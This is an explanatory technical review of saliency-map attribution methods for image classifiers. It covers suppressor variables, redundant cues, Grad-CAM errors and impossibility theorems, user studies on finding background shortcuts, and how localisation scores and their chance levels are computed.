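The brightness of the object patch isn't enough to tell boats from cars, because a car on a bright day is paler than a boat on a dull one. The background is equally bright for both, so it can't separate them by itself either. A classifier that subtracts the background's brightness from the object's is right every time. Its gradient with respect to the object and background is (1, −1), so half of the saliency map's total absolute value lies on the background.

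Statisticians call such a background a suppressor variable, which is an input that carries no information about the class but helps the model remove noise from an input that does. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a version with random noise in both patches. In the best linear classifier, the background's weight relative to the object's is

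−c × σ₁ / σ₂

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two patches, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the object patch and the background. If c is 0.8 and the object patch is three times as noisy, the ratio is −2.4. The background would then get more than twice the object's share of a gradient map, although it predicts nothing.

Wilming and colleagues derived formulas showing that the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP (a family of methods that estimate Shapley values) all give the suppressor a nonzero value. Deletion tests also credit the suppressor. If a tester sets the background of the bright-day car to 0, the classifier's output goes from −1 to 2, and its prediction changes to "boat". The test would therefore rate a map as faithful if it marks the background.

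Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, propose a stricter requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it marks an input as important only when the input is statistically associated with the class. They argue that without this property, nobody can use a map to check whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. For images, they name lighting, weather and objects that partly cover the main object as possible suppressors.

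One method that meets the requirement for linear models is Pattern, which replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. Over the four photographs in the table, the covariance is 1 for the object patch and 0 for the background, so the map marks only the object.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the idea with a method called PatternLocal. In their toy example, two inputs carry signals, x₁ = s₁ + d and x₂ = s₂ − d, and a third, x₃ = d, is a suppressor. The class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so the best classifier uses the sign of

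(x₁ − x₃) × (x₂ + x₃)

With s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, the slopes of this product are −1, 2 and 3, so the suppressor has the steepest slope. PatternLocal fits a linear model around the photograph, then relates each input to that model's output across similar training examples, which gives the suppressor a value of zero. Gjølbye and colleagues report that it produces fewer false positives than other methods on artificial images with known suppressors. PatternLocal needs the training data, and enough examples that resemble the photograph.

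#### Whether the map is wrong

Defenders of the ordinary methods reply that the gradient of (1, −1) is correct because changing the background patch does change the output. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the application. They recommend attributions that are true to the model for finding out how it will respond to altered inputs, and attributions that are true to the data for learning about the world.

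Haufe and colleagues concede that most methods aim only to find the inputs a model uses, but they question what "using" an input means. When the sun comes out in a real scene, the object patch and the background brighten together and the classifier's output stays the same, but the output changes if someone edits the brightness of only the background pixels in a photograph.

For a comparison of object focus, the defenders are right that the background share reflects a real dependence, but it isn't evidence of a shortcut. This classifier would be guessing if it were shown only the backgrounds, and a model with perfect object focus would do worse on real photographs. Swapping the background can still do harm even when Pattern or PatternLocal gives the background a zero.

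It is uncertain how much suppressors contribute to the maps of real networks. Wilming and colleagues describe their linear case as a minimal counterexample, and do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly unrelated to the class. In *Feature salience*, the watermark that didn't predict the label could act as a suppressor. How strongly the maps marked the watermark's area depended far more on whether a watermark was visible in the test image, which explained more than 45% of the variation, than on whether the watermark had predicted the class in training, which explained at most 3%.

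### Either cue would be enough

The opposite error is a map that leaves out background the model could rely on. It occurs when the object and background support the same answer. Suppose the boat score is the larger of o and b, and the classifier answers "boat" if the score is above 0.5. In one photograph, o = 1 and b = 0.9. The table compares this classifier with one that uses only the object.

| Measure | Larger of o and b: boat | Larger of o and b: water | Only o: boat | Only o: water |
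|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drop in score when hidden | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
| Score when shown alone | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The gradient and Integrated Gradients show perfect object focus for both classifiers, even though the first would also classify the water alone as "boat". Hiding the boat reveals the difference, because the score drops by 0.1 for the first classifier and by 1 for the second. Dividing each map by its largest value, as most display programs do, would erase this difference.

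The map is also unstable. If the water signal rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the gradient moves entirely to the water, although the classifier is the same and the photograph has barely changed. Averaging the maps over many photographs would reveal some of this, but only if the water is the stronger cue in a fair number of them.

Shapley values handle this case best because they include the water's effect when the boat is absent. But to use them, we have to define "absent". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two versions. The interventional version replaces the missing input independently of the others, while the conditional version replaces it with a value that is likely given the remaining inputs.

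Suppose that boat and water always occur together, in half of all photographs, and that the classifier outputs 1 if there is a boat and 0 if there isn't, without using the water. The average output is 0.5 and a photograph with both gets 1, so the method divides the difference of 0.5 between boat and water. When only the water is known, the expected output is 1 in the conditional version, because water always occurs with a boat, but still 0.5 in the interventional version.

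| Version | Boat | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Experts disagree about whether to use the interventional or the conditional version. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional one evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that never occur in the data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) argues that these unrealistic combinations make it possible to tell which of two correlated inputs the model depends on. It adds that many other explanation methods face the same choice.

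The interventional version is better for judging background reliance, because the conditional version would show background focus even for a classifier that ignores the background.

#### Redundancy between models

When cues are redundant, equally accurate models can also have different maps. Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, imagine images made of two identical halves. One classifier uses only the left half and another uses only the right. They are equally accurate, but their correct maps mark different halves.

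Żołna and colleagues wanted a map of everything that any classifier could use, so they trained a network to produce masks against a changing collection of classifiers. The network's error in locating ImageNet objects was 36.1%, compared with 53.5% when they trained it against one fixed classifier. Such a map helps find all the evidence in a medical scan, but it cannot show which part of that evidence a particular model uses. Żołna and colleagues note that two good classifiers are unlikely to use completely separate pixels in ordinary photographs.

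*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, claims that when inputs carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the boat example, one model may depend more on the boat and an equally good model more on the water. A faithful ranking then has to differ between the two models, a stable ranking has to be the same for both, and a complete ranking has to put either boat or water first.

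Saliency maps should differ between two models that use different cues. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn from a single model which cue matters in the world, but it matters less for comparing the models themselves. Even then, another training run of the same architecture might favour the other cue.

### Positions inside the network

CAM, Grad-CAM and attention maps mark positions in an inner layer, and users read those positions as the corresponding parts of the photograph. But a unit whose position corresponds to a boat may have got its information from elsewhere in the photograph.

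An image might be a row of three cells, with a boat in the middle and water on either side. An early feature responds to water, with values of 4, 0 and 4. A filter in the next layer averages each cell's left and right neighbours, counting anything outside the image as zero, so its output is 0, 4 and 0. If the boat logit is the sum of these values, a CAM marks only the boat, even though the whole logit came from the water. Painting over the water would reduce the logit to zero, while painting over the boat with anything other than water would leave it unchanged.

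Methods that trace contributions back to the image can avoid this error. In the example, multiplying each value of the early feature by its slope gives 2 for each water cell and 0 for the boat. The plain gradient doesn't avoid the error, because the slope is 1 at the boat cell and 0.5 at each water cell, so water painted over the boat would raise the logit twice as much as the same amount of water on either side. Grad-CAM did well in the tests with pasted objects, so strong mixing of this kind may be uncommon in the networks tested there. Those tests don't rule it out for other networks, and deeper layers can gather information from a wider area.

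Grad-CAM adds an error of its own because it averages the slopes over each feature map. Suppose one feature has a value of 2 on the boat and 4 on the water, and the classifier uses it only on the boat:

| | Boat | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Feature value | 2 | 4 |
| Slope of the logit | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM (value × average slope of 0.5) | 1 | 2 |
| HiResCAM (value × own slope) | 2 | 0 |

Grad-CAM marks the water twice as strongly as the boat, although the water's value has no effect on the class score. Draelos and Carin developed HiResCAM to correct this error, which comes from averaging the slopes within each feature map. The averaging does no harm in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, where those slopes are already equal. It matters mainly for networks that end differently and for maps of earlier layers.

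HiResCAM also maps positions in an inner layer, so it doesn't solve the mixing problem. It also doesn't always do better in practice, as its deletion scores on the breast scans showed. Averaging may help where individual slopes are noisy.

#### Background tokens in transformers

The storage tokens that Darcet and colleagues found on uniform background are an extreme case of mixing. Suppose that just before the last layer, a sky token contains 0.8 of the boat signal and 0.2 of the sky's own, while the boat token contains only the boat signal. The class token takes 0.9 of its information from the sky token and 0.1 from the boat token. The boat's share is then

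0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82

and the sky's is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. An attention map would put 90% on the sky, although 82% of the information came from the boat.

Removing the sky from the image and removing its token would also have different effects. Repainting the sky's pixels affects only the 0.18, but deleting the token just before the last layer removes 0.9 of what the class token receives. So even a large effect from deleting a background token at that stage doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the background.

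Registers remove such attention peaks, so the attention maps of a model with registers and one without could suggest a difference in object focus when the models differ only in where they store information. Methods that trace contributions back to the pixels avoid this confusion because they follow the information to where it entered the network.

### The impossibility theorems

Each of the cases so far has a partial remedy, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They show that an important family of methods cannot, in general, determine whether a model responds to a given input. Methods in this family have two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the values add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for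 each input, each input gets the value it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the small range the user asks about, as a black baseline normally does. Finally, it assumes that the set of possible models includes ones that combine any chosen behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, which ordinary ReLU networks can do.

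Suppose a user wants to know whether the output responds when the brightness of the water, now 1, changes by up to 0.1. Here are four possible ways for the output to depend on it, with black as 0:

| Output as the brightness rises from 0 | Integrated Gradients | Gradient at 1 | Change if brightness moves by 0.1 | Change if the water turns black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0 | 0 | None | None |
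| 1 until 0.8, falls to 0.5 at 0.9, then rises by 5 per unit | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | None |
| Rises from 0 to 1 by 0.5, then stays at 1 | 1 | 0 | None | 1 |
| Rises from 0 to 0.5 by 0.9, then rises by 5 per unit | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Integrated Gradients can give a value of 0 both to a model that ignores small changes and to one that responds strongly to them. It can also give a value of 1 to both kinds of model. Whatever rule users apply to the value, they can't tell from it alone which kind of model they have.

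The theorem generalises this to any rule that uses the attribution to decide whether the model responds. Such a rule has some chance of correctly identifying a model that responds, and some chance of correctly identifying one that doesn't. When each chance is measured on the model where the rule does worst, the two add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result from single inputs to groups, so it also applies to the pixels of a background.

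#### What escapes the theorem

The plain gradient avoids this problem if the user asks only about sufficiently small changes. In the table, it gives the right answer for changes of 0.1 in all four rows but the wrong answer for the black water in two of them, so its success with small changes doesn't extend to replacing a background.

Integrated Gradients correctly gives the size of the effect of black water in every row. One can fairly object that the theorem tests the method for something it was not designed to measure. This objection holds when the effects of different inputs add up, but it fails for the classifier that takes the larger of o and b. There, Integrated Gradients gave the boat a value of 1, but hiding the boat lowered the score by only 0.1.

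Linear models are another exception, because the attribution determines their behaviour exactly. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM and occlusion, which lack the completeness property, but this doesn't show that they work.

Another objection is that worst cases may be rare. In response, Bilodeau and colleagues show that, on average over a very simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. This error rate is high but better than chance.

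The paper also reports experiments with ten trained networks for each of eight datasets. For the three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), the experiments tested whether saliency methods could predict if changing one pixel by up to 10% of its range would affect the output unusually strongly. Integrated Gradients, SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. The image results are weaker evidence about object focus, because they concern ten sampled pixels per image, one at a time, while a comparison of object and background adds up the values of thousands of pixels.

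The reliable alternative is to change the input and run the model again, many times if necessary. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for a model whose output cannot change faster than a known rate. For one input, if the range of interest is 0.1, the smallest effect that matters is 0.01 and the output changes by at most 1 per unit, the chance of detecting a dependence after n random trials is

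1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ

which is about 89% for ten trials. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and for ten pixels their estimate is already about 20,000. Nobody can test every possible background this way, so the tester has to decide which changes to the background matter.

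## Looking for background shortcuts in maps

People usually look for a background shortcut by making saliency maps for some photographs, checking them for bright areas off the object, and guessing from those areas what the model has learned. The guess can be no more reliable than the maps, and the search also depends on the person, who has to pick photographs that contain the cue, notice the bright area, and work out what in it matters.

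### Wolves and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave the best-known demonstration in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

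The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier had misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw LIME explanations for the same photographs and answered again.

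| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably did help, but no group answered twice without them, so part of the change could come from a second look at the two mistakes. The students also never saw explanations for a sound classifier, and those might have made them suspicious too. Snow is also an easy cue to spot, since 12 students had thought of it from the predictions alone. The experiment is good evidence that people can recognise an obvious shortcut when a map marks it, but it didn't measure how often a search through maps finds a real one.

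### Sorting many maps

Looking at maps one by one is too slow for a large dataset. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) group similar maps so that a person only has to examine the groups. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), makes an LRP map for each image of a class and measures how similar the maps are. It then uses these similarities to compute eigenvalues, which indicate how many separate groups there are.

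Suppose two boat maps are bright at the bottom and two are bright in the centre. The similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs. In a simple version of the calculation, the program builds a matrix with each map's total similarity to the others on the diagonal and the pairwise similarities, with their signs flipped, everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. The jump after the second value indicates two groups, and the user has to work out what the maps in each group have in common.

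SpRAy found four groups among the "horse" maps of an older type of classifier. One group highlighted a horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding scenery, and two highlighted a copyright tag, one in portrait-format photographs and the other in landscape-format ones.

The result for aeroplanes is more impressive, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this shortcut when they looked through maps of all 20 classes by eye. After grouping the maps, they suspected that a deep network was using the padding added at the image borders to make the photographs square. On aeroplane photographs, this padding was mostly plain blue. They confirmed the suspicion by changing how they padded the images, which strongly changed the network's output.

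*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapts SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting the intermediate results of the clustering in two dimensions, where a person can look for clusters. But Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to sort images by whether a cue was present, on small datasets where the cue and the label almost always occurred together. They report that it struggled with complex features and with groups of very unequal size. The difficulty with unequal groups is a serious weakness, because a network is most likely to learn a shortcut when exceptions are rare. If only three boats in a thousand are in dry dock, for example, there are too few maps of them to form a clear cluster.

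### Labelling a network's features

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) ask people to judge a network's internal features instead of its maps for single images. The features are neurons in the layer just before the class scores of a robust model, trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to images. For each neuron and class, people look at the five images that activate the neuron most and label the feature "core" if it is part of the object and "spurious" if it isn't. The neuron's activation map then serves as a mask for that feature in many other images, without further labelling.

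*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extends the labels to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with five features for each. Workers judged 4,370 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs to be core and 630 to be spurious. At least one feature was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15 of those. When checked on a larger set of images, the activation maps still marked the same thing for 96.5% of the core features but only 86.8% of the spurious ones.

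This search is more systematic than browsing through maps. Singla and Feizi report that several popular ImageNet models rely heavily on spurious features. The list comes from one model's neurons, so another model may use cues that are not on it. Some of the spurious features are in the foreground, not the background. Activation maps, like CAM, can also mark the wrong place.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

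Ribeiro and colleagues knew about the snow before they made any maps. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether maps also help people who don't know what to look for. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs, and added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

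To test whether a network relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class. For a normal network, the share that switched had to be below 10% for every cue and class.

They then made maps for images with the tag and used SSIM to compare them with an ideal map that marked only the tag:

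| Method | Hands: network uses the tag | Hands: normal network | Dogs: network uses the tag | Dogs: normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the scores for the two kinds of network are close, and the plain gradient's score is higher for the network that ignores the tag. As with the watermarks in *Feature salience*, a tag that is bright in a saliency map is weak evidence that the network uses it. For the blurred background, the maps hardly matched the ideal, scoring between 0.13 and 0.35 across all methods and datasets.

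A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it. For hand X-rays without the tag, the maps from the two networks had an SSIM of 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods and 0.75 with guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning. Only the guided backpropagation score clearly supports this, because by their own scale the other scores mean weak similarity. But a user with a single network has no normal network for comparison, and maps from two normal training runs may also differ.

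Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that such similarity scores are hard to interpret. In their toy example, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known shortcut, compared with 1 for perfect maps. They propose training a second classifier to predict from a map whether the network behind it uses a shortcut. For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that used the cue and 100 that didn't. They trained the second classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30.

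With Integrated Gradients maps, the second classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and at least 98.7% on another. On the second set, it succeeded even with images that had no cue and belonged to unrelated classes, in which a person would see nothing unusual. So the maps contain information about shortcuts that people miss. That information is hard to use, because the second classifier needs dozens of networks already known to have the shortcut, and someone who has one network and doesn't suspect a shortcut won't have them.

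Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants were warned about possible shortcuts. Among those who weren't, the median rating for the shortcut model was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with predictions alone. The normal model got 4 either way. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the shortcut model, and the median was still 3 among people who had been warned. The only group that clearly rejected it, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user names, such as stripes.

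In 2023, Casper and colleagues compared 16 saliency methods on networks with a hidden trigger, a small inserted pattern that makes the network give a chosen answer. They measured the average difference between each map and a mask of the trigger. Most methods usually did better than an edge detector, but only occlusion consistently did better than a blank map.

A blank map is hard to beat when the trigger is small. If the trigger covers 4% of the image, a blank map has an average error of 0.04. A map with the value 1 on the trigger and 0.05 everywhere else has a larger error, 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048, even though anyone looking at it would see the trigger at once. The comparison shows that most of the maps were imprecise, but a person might still have seen the trigger in them.

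### Choosing models and predicting their answers

Explanations have helped people choose between text classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two that sorted documents into Christianity and atheism. One had learned from accidental cues such as author names, and the other was a cleaned-up version. The first scored higher on the original test documents (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Most participants who saw the words important to each classifier picked the cleaned-up one. However, the study had no group without explanations, and a highlighted name is easier to recognise as a bad cue than a bright patch of sea in a saliency map.

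In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested image classifiers and included a group that saw no maps. They recruited 43 people with machine learning experience, about six for each of seven conditions. In one task, participants chose which of two models was more likely to classify an image correctly as containing a bus or train. One model had learned from correct labels, and the other from photographs of cars, vans and trucks wrongly labelled as buses and trains. In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer.

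Besides real maps, the researchers tested idealised ones, drawn by simple rules to point to the right answer. Participants saw maps either only with the 32 training examples or with the test questions as well:

| Maps | Choosing the model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
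| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Idealised, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Idealised, examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without maps was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a useful improvement, and it didn't test shortcuts. Still, people interpreted the idealised maps in widely different ways, even though these maps should have made choosing the model easy.

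Of the 13 participants who saw Grad-CAM maps, six wrote that the model trained on cars focused more on the background, the surroundings or the edges of the image. That may be a fair description of its maps, but the main difference between the models was that one detected cars, and few people with real maps mentioned its false alarms on cars.

Maps helped slightly in an earlier study by Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. In it, 64 people predicted whether a network would recognise a cat or horse in 14 new images. For each image, they saw 12 similar examples with the network's results, and half the participants also saw LRP maps of the examples. Those with maps were right 60.7% of the time and those without 55.1%, a difference that only just reached significance (p = 0.045). Both groups were poor at predicting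 the network's mistakes.

Participants who saw the maps also mentioned legs, tails and outlines more often than those who didn't, and mentioned the background and colour less often. A user searching for background shortcuts may therefore be less likely to think of one after seeing maps that highlight the animal.

### When the maps fall on the object

If a map is bright on a watermark, the user can cover the watermark, or paste it onto other images, and see whether the model's answer changes. Maps that are bright only on the boats give the user no such cue to test, and they don't show that there is no shortcut. The user may have looked at the wrong photographs. If one boat photograph in 50 has a watermark, there is a 67% chance that a random sample of 20 contains none. The map may also explain the wrong class, which is why Adebayo and colleagues advise making it for the class that the suspected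 cue favours. Or the boat and the water may each be enough for the model's answer, in which case the map can leave out the water.

Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that colour, contrast and lighting can influence a network but can't be tied to particular pixels, so a saliency map has no location to mark for them. Texture has the same problem as the colour cue in Google PAIR's classifier, because the map can highlight the animal whether or not the network uses the cue.

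In a saliency map, reliance on a colour cast can look like reliance on the background. Suppose that most boat photographs were taken at dusk and that a classifier's boat score is simply the average blue value of the image. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel's blue value is 1/50,176, so the gradient map is uniform. A boat that fills 20% of the picture accounts for 20% of the map, and the water accounts for the other 80%. But replacing the water with a quay in the same blue light would leave the score unchanged, while removing the blue cast from the whole photograph would lower it.

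## Turning a map into an object-focus score

Comparing models over hundreds of photographs requires a number for each map. This number, the localisation score, measures how well the map agrees with an object mask. In the colour-cast example, the boat filled 20% of the picture, so 20% of a uniform map's total fell on it. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its chance level, the score that an uninformative map would get on the same image.

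### Five scores and their chance levels

The simplest score uses only the brightest point of the map. In the pointing game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced, a map scores a hit if this point lies on an object of the chosen class. The result for a set of images is

hits / (hits + misses)

The probability that a random point hits the object is the object's share of the image's pixels. In the original experiments, points up to 15 pixels outside the object also counted as hits, to be fair to coarse maps. This margin raises the chance level, especially for small objects. For a 32×32-pixel square well inside a 224×224-pixel image, it raises the chance level from 2.0% to 7.7%.

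The share of saliency inside the mask uses the whole map:

saliency on the object / saliency on the whole image

A map can be scored by whether its peak falls inside the object or by the share of its saliency that does. For both scores, the chance level is the object's share of the pixels. The two scores can differ widely for the same maps. In *G-CAME* (2023), which explains object detectors, maps from a method called D-RISE had their peak inside the object's box 86% of the time, but only 18.4% of their saliency lay there.

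Intersection over union, or IoU, requires a threshold that separates bright pixels from the rest. The score is

pixels that are both bright and on the object / pixels that are either

*Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) counts the brightest 30% of pixels as salient. If a share q of the pixels is salient and the object covers a share p, the intersection over union expected by chance is about qp / (q + p − qp).

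The outside-inside relevance ratio, from Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, corrects for area by comparing averages:

average saliency of a background pixel / average saliency of an object pixel

A uniform map scores 1, and a lower ratio means more object focus. The energy lift is the base-2 logarithm of the inverse of this ratio, so a uniform map scores 0 bits and a higher score means more object focus. Each extra bit doubles the inverse ratio. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses the energy lift to score saliency maps of mammograms.

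Two invented images of 10,000 pixels show why the correction matters. In the first, the object fills 20% of the image and gets 50% of the saliency. In the second, it fills 60% of the image and gets 60% of the saliency. To calculate IoU, suppose 1,500 of the 3,000 most salient pixels lie on the object in the first image and 1,800 of 3,000 in the second.

| Score | First image | Chance | Second image | Chance |
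|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Hit or miss | 20% | Hit or miss | 60% |
| Share of saliency | 50% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| IoU | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outside-inside ratio | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Energy lift | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The raw share ranks the second image higher, even though an object pixel gets four times as much saliency as a background pixel in the first image. In the second, object and background pixels get the same amount, so the map shows no more object focus than a uniform one.

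IoU ranks the images correctly here, but its maximum also depends on the object's size. With 3,000 bright pixels, even a perfect map could score only 0.67 in the first image and 0.5 in the second.

The energy lift has a similar limit. If the object gets no saliency, the logarithm is infinite, so Jaheen mixes 1% of a uniform map into every map before computing it. This only lowers the first image's score from 2 to 1.98 bits, but it caps the score at about 9.0 bits for an object that fills 20% of the image and 7.4 bits for one that fills 60%. Small objects can therefore still score higher than large ones, so comparisons between sets of photographs should take object size into account.

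### Thresholds

Suppose 500 of the object's 2,000 pixels have a map value of 1 and the other 1,500 have 0.4. In the background, 2,000 pixels have a value of 0.2 and the rest have 0.

| Threshold, as a share of the maximum | Pixels kept | Of these, on the object | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 10% | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 |

If a second model's map had a value of 1.5 instead of 1 on the brightest part of the object, the 30% threshold would rise to 0.45 and the IoU would fall from 1 to 0.25. The second map would have more of its saliency on the object but a much lower score.

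The choice of threshold also matters with real maps. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) found that, in radar images, a box drawn around the bright pixels fitted the target when the threshold was 45% of the maximum but included too much background at 30%. The best threshold varied from image to image.

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) calls fixed thresholds misleading because the best threshold depends on the data and the architecture. Some methods that spread the map more widely than CAM had looked better at a fixed threshold, but most of this advantage disappeared when each method used its own best threshold. For masks, the paper recommends pixel average precision, which covers all thresholds. At each threshold, precision is the share of the kept pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the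 object's pixels that are kept. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. A random map scores about the object's share of the image's pixels. Both maps in the example score a perfect 1, because in each map every object pixel is brighter than every background pixel.

Other papers choose the threshold by how much of the saliency it keeps. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) counts how many of the kept points fall inside the object's box. Its method scored higher than Guided Grad-CAM only when the kept points held at least 67% of the saliency. *SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) keeps the smallest set of patches that holds half of the attention and calls the resulting IoU "Attention-IoU". The original Attention-IoU compares the continuous values of a Grad-CAM map with the mask, so results from the two scores may not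 be comparable.

A score labelled "IoU" may also be adjusted for accuracy. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) weights its localisation scores by classification accuracy. If this means multiplying the two, maps with an IoU of 0.40 would score 0.36 for a model that is right 90% of the time and 0.28 for one that is right 70% of the time, even though their object focus is the same. The paper also reports "Compact IoU", which divides the overlap by the number of bright pixels alone. This prevents large bright regions from inflating the score, but a map that marks only one small part of the object can score 1.

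For some accurate maps, no threshold separates the object from the background. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* gives the example of ducks, whose feet are visible in fewer duck photographs than water is. Suppose an accurate map of the evidence for "duck" has values of 0.9 on the head, 0.6 on the water and 0.4 on the feet. Any threshold that keeps the feet also keeps the water. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) likewise notes that misses in the pointing game may be the most informative results, since they can indicate that the classifier uses the background.

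### Negative values

Methods such as LRP and occlusion also produce negative values, and the share of saliency depends on what happens to them. Suppose the object's positive values add up to 60 and its negative ones to −10, while the background has 30 and −20:

- Counting only positive values, the object's share is 60/90, or 67%.
- With absolute values, it is 70/120, or 58%.
- With signed sums, it is 50/60, or 83%.

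The signed version isn't really a share, because it exceeds 100% when the background's total is negative. Positive values are best for measuring where the evidence for a class lies, and Jaheen uses only these. But *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) reports that pixels with negative contributions also matter to the decision and help locate the object, so the negative part's share is worth computing separately. Grad-CAM discards negative values, so comparing its score with an absolute-value score from another method mixes two different quantities.

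### Boxes, shadows and borders

Many datasets provide only a rectangular box around each object. Bach and colleagues warn that their outside-inside ratio is imprecise for slim objects at an angle, such as an aeroplane taking off, because the box also contains a lot of sky. A boat's shadow or reflection raises a different problem because it lies outside the mask even though the boat causes it.

Borders matter because a classifier may use an object's outline, and saliency on an outline easily spills over the edge of the mask. In one of Bach and colleagues' examples, much of the relevance in a neural network's LRP map was on the border of a sheep. Enlarging a coarse map has a similar effect. In the earlier boat example, the boat kept only 56% of its saliency after interpolation.

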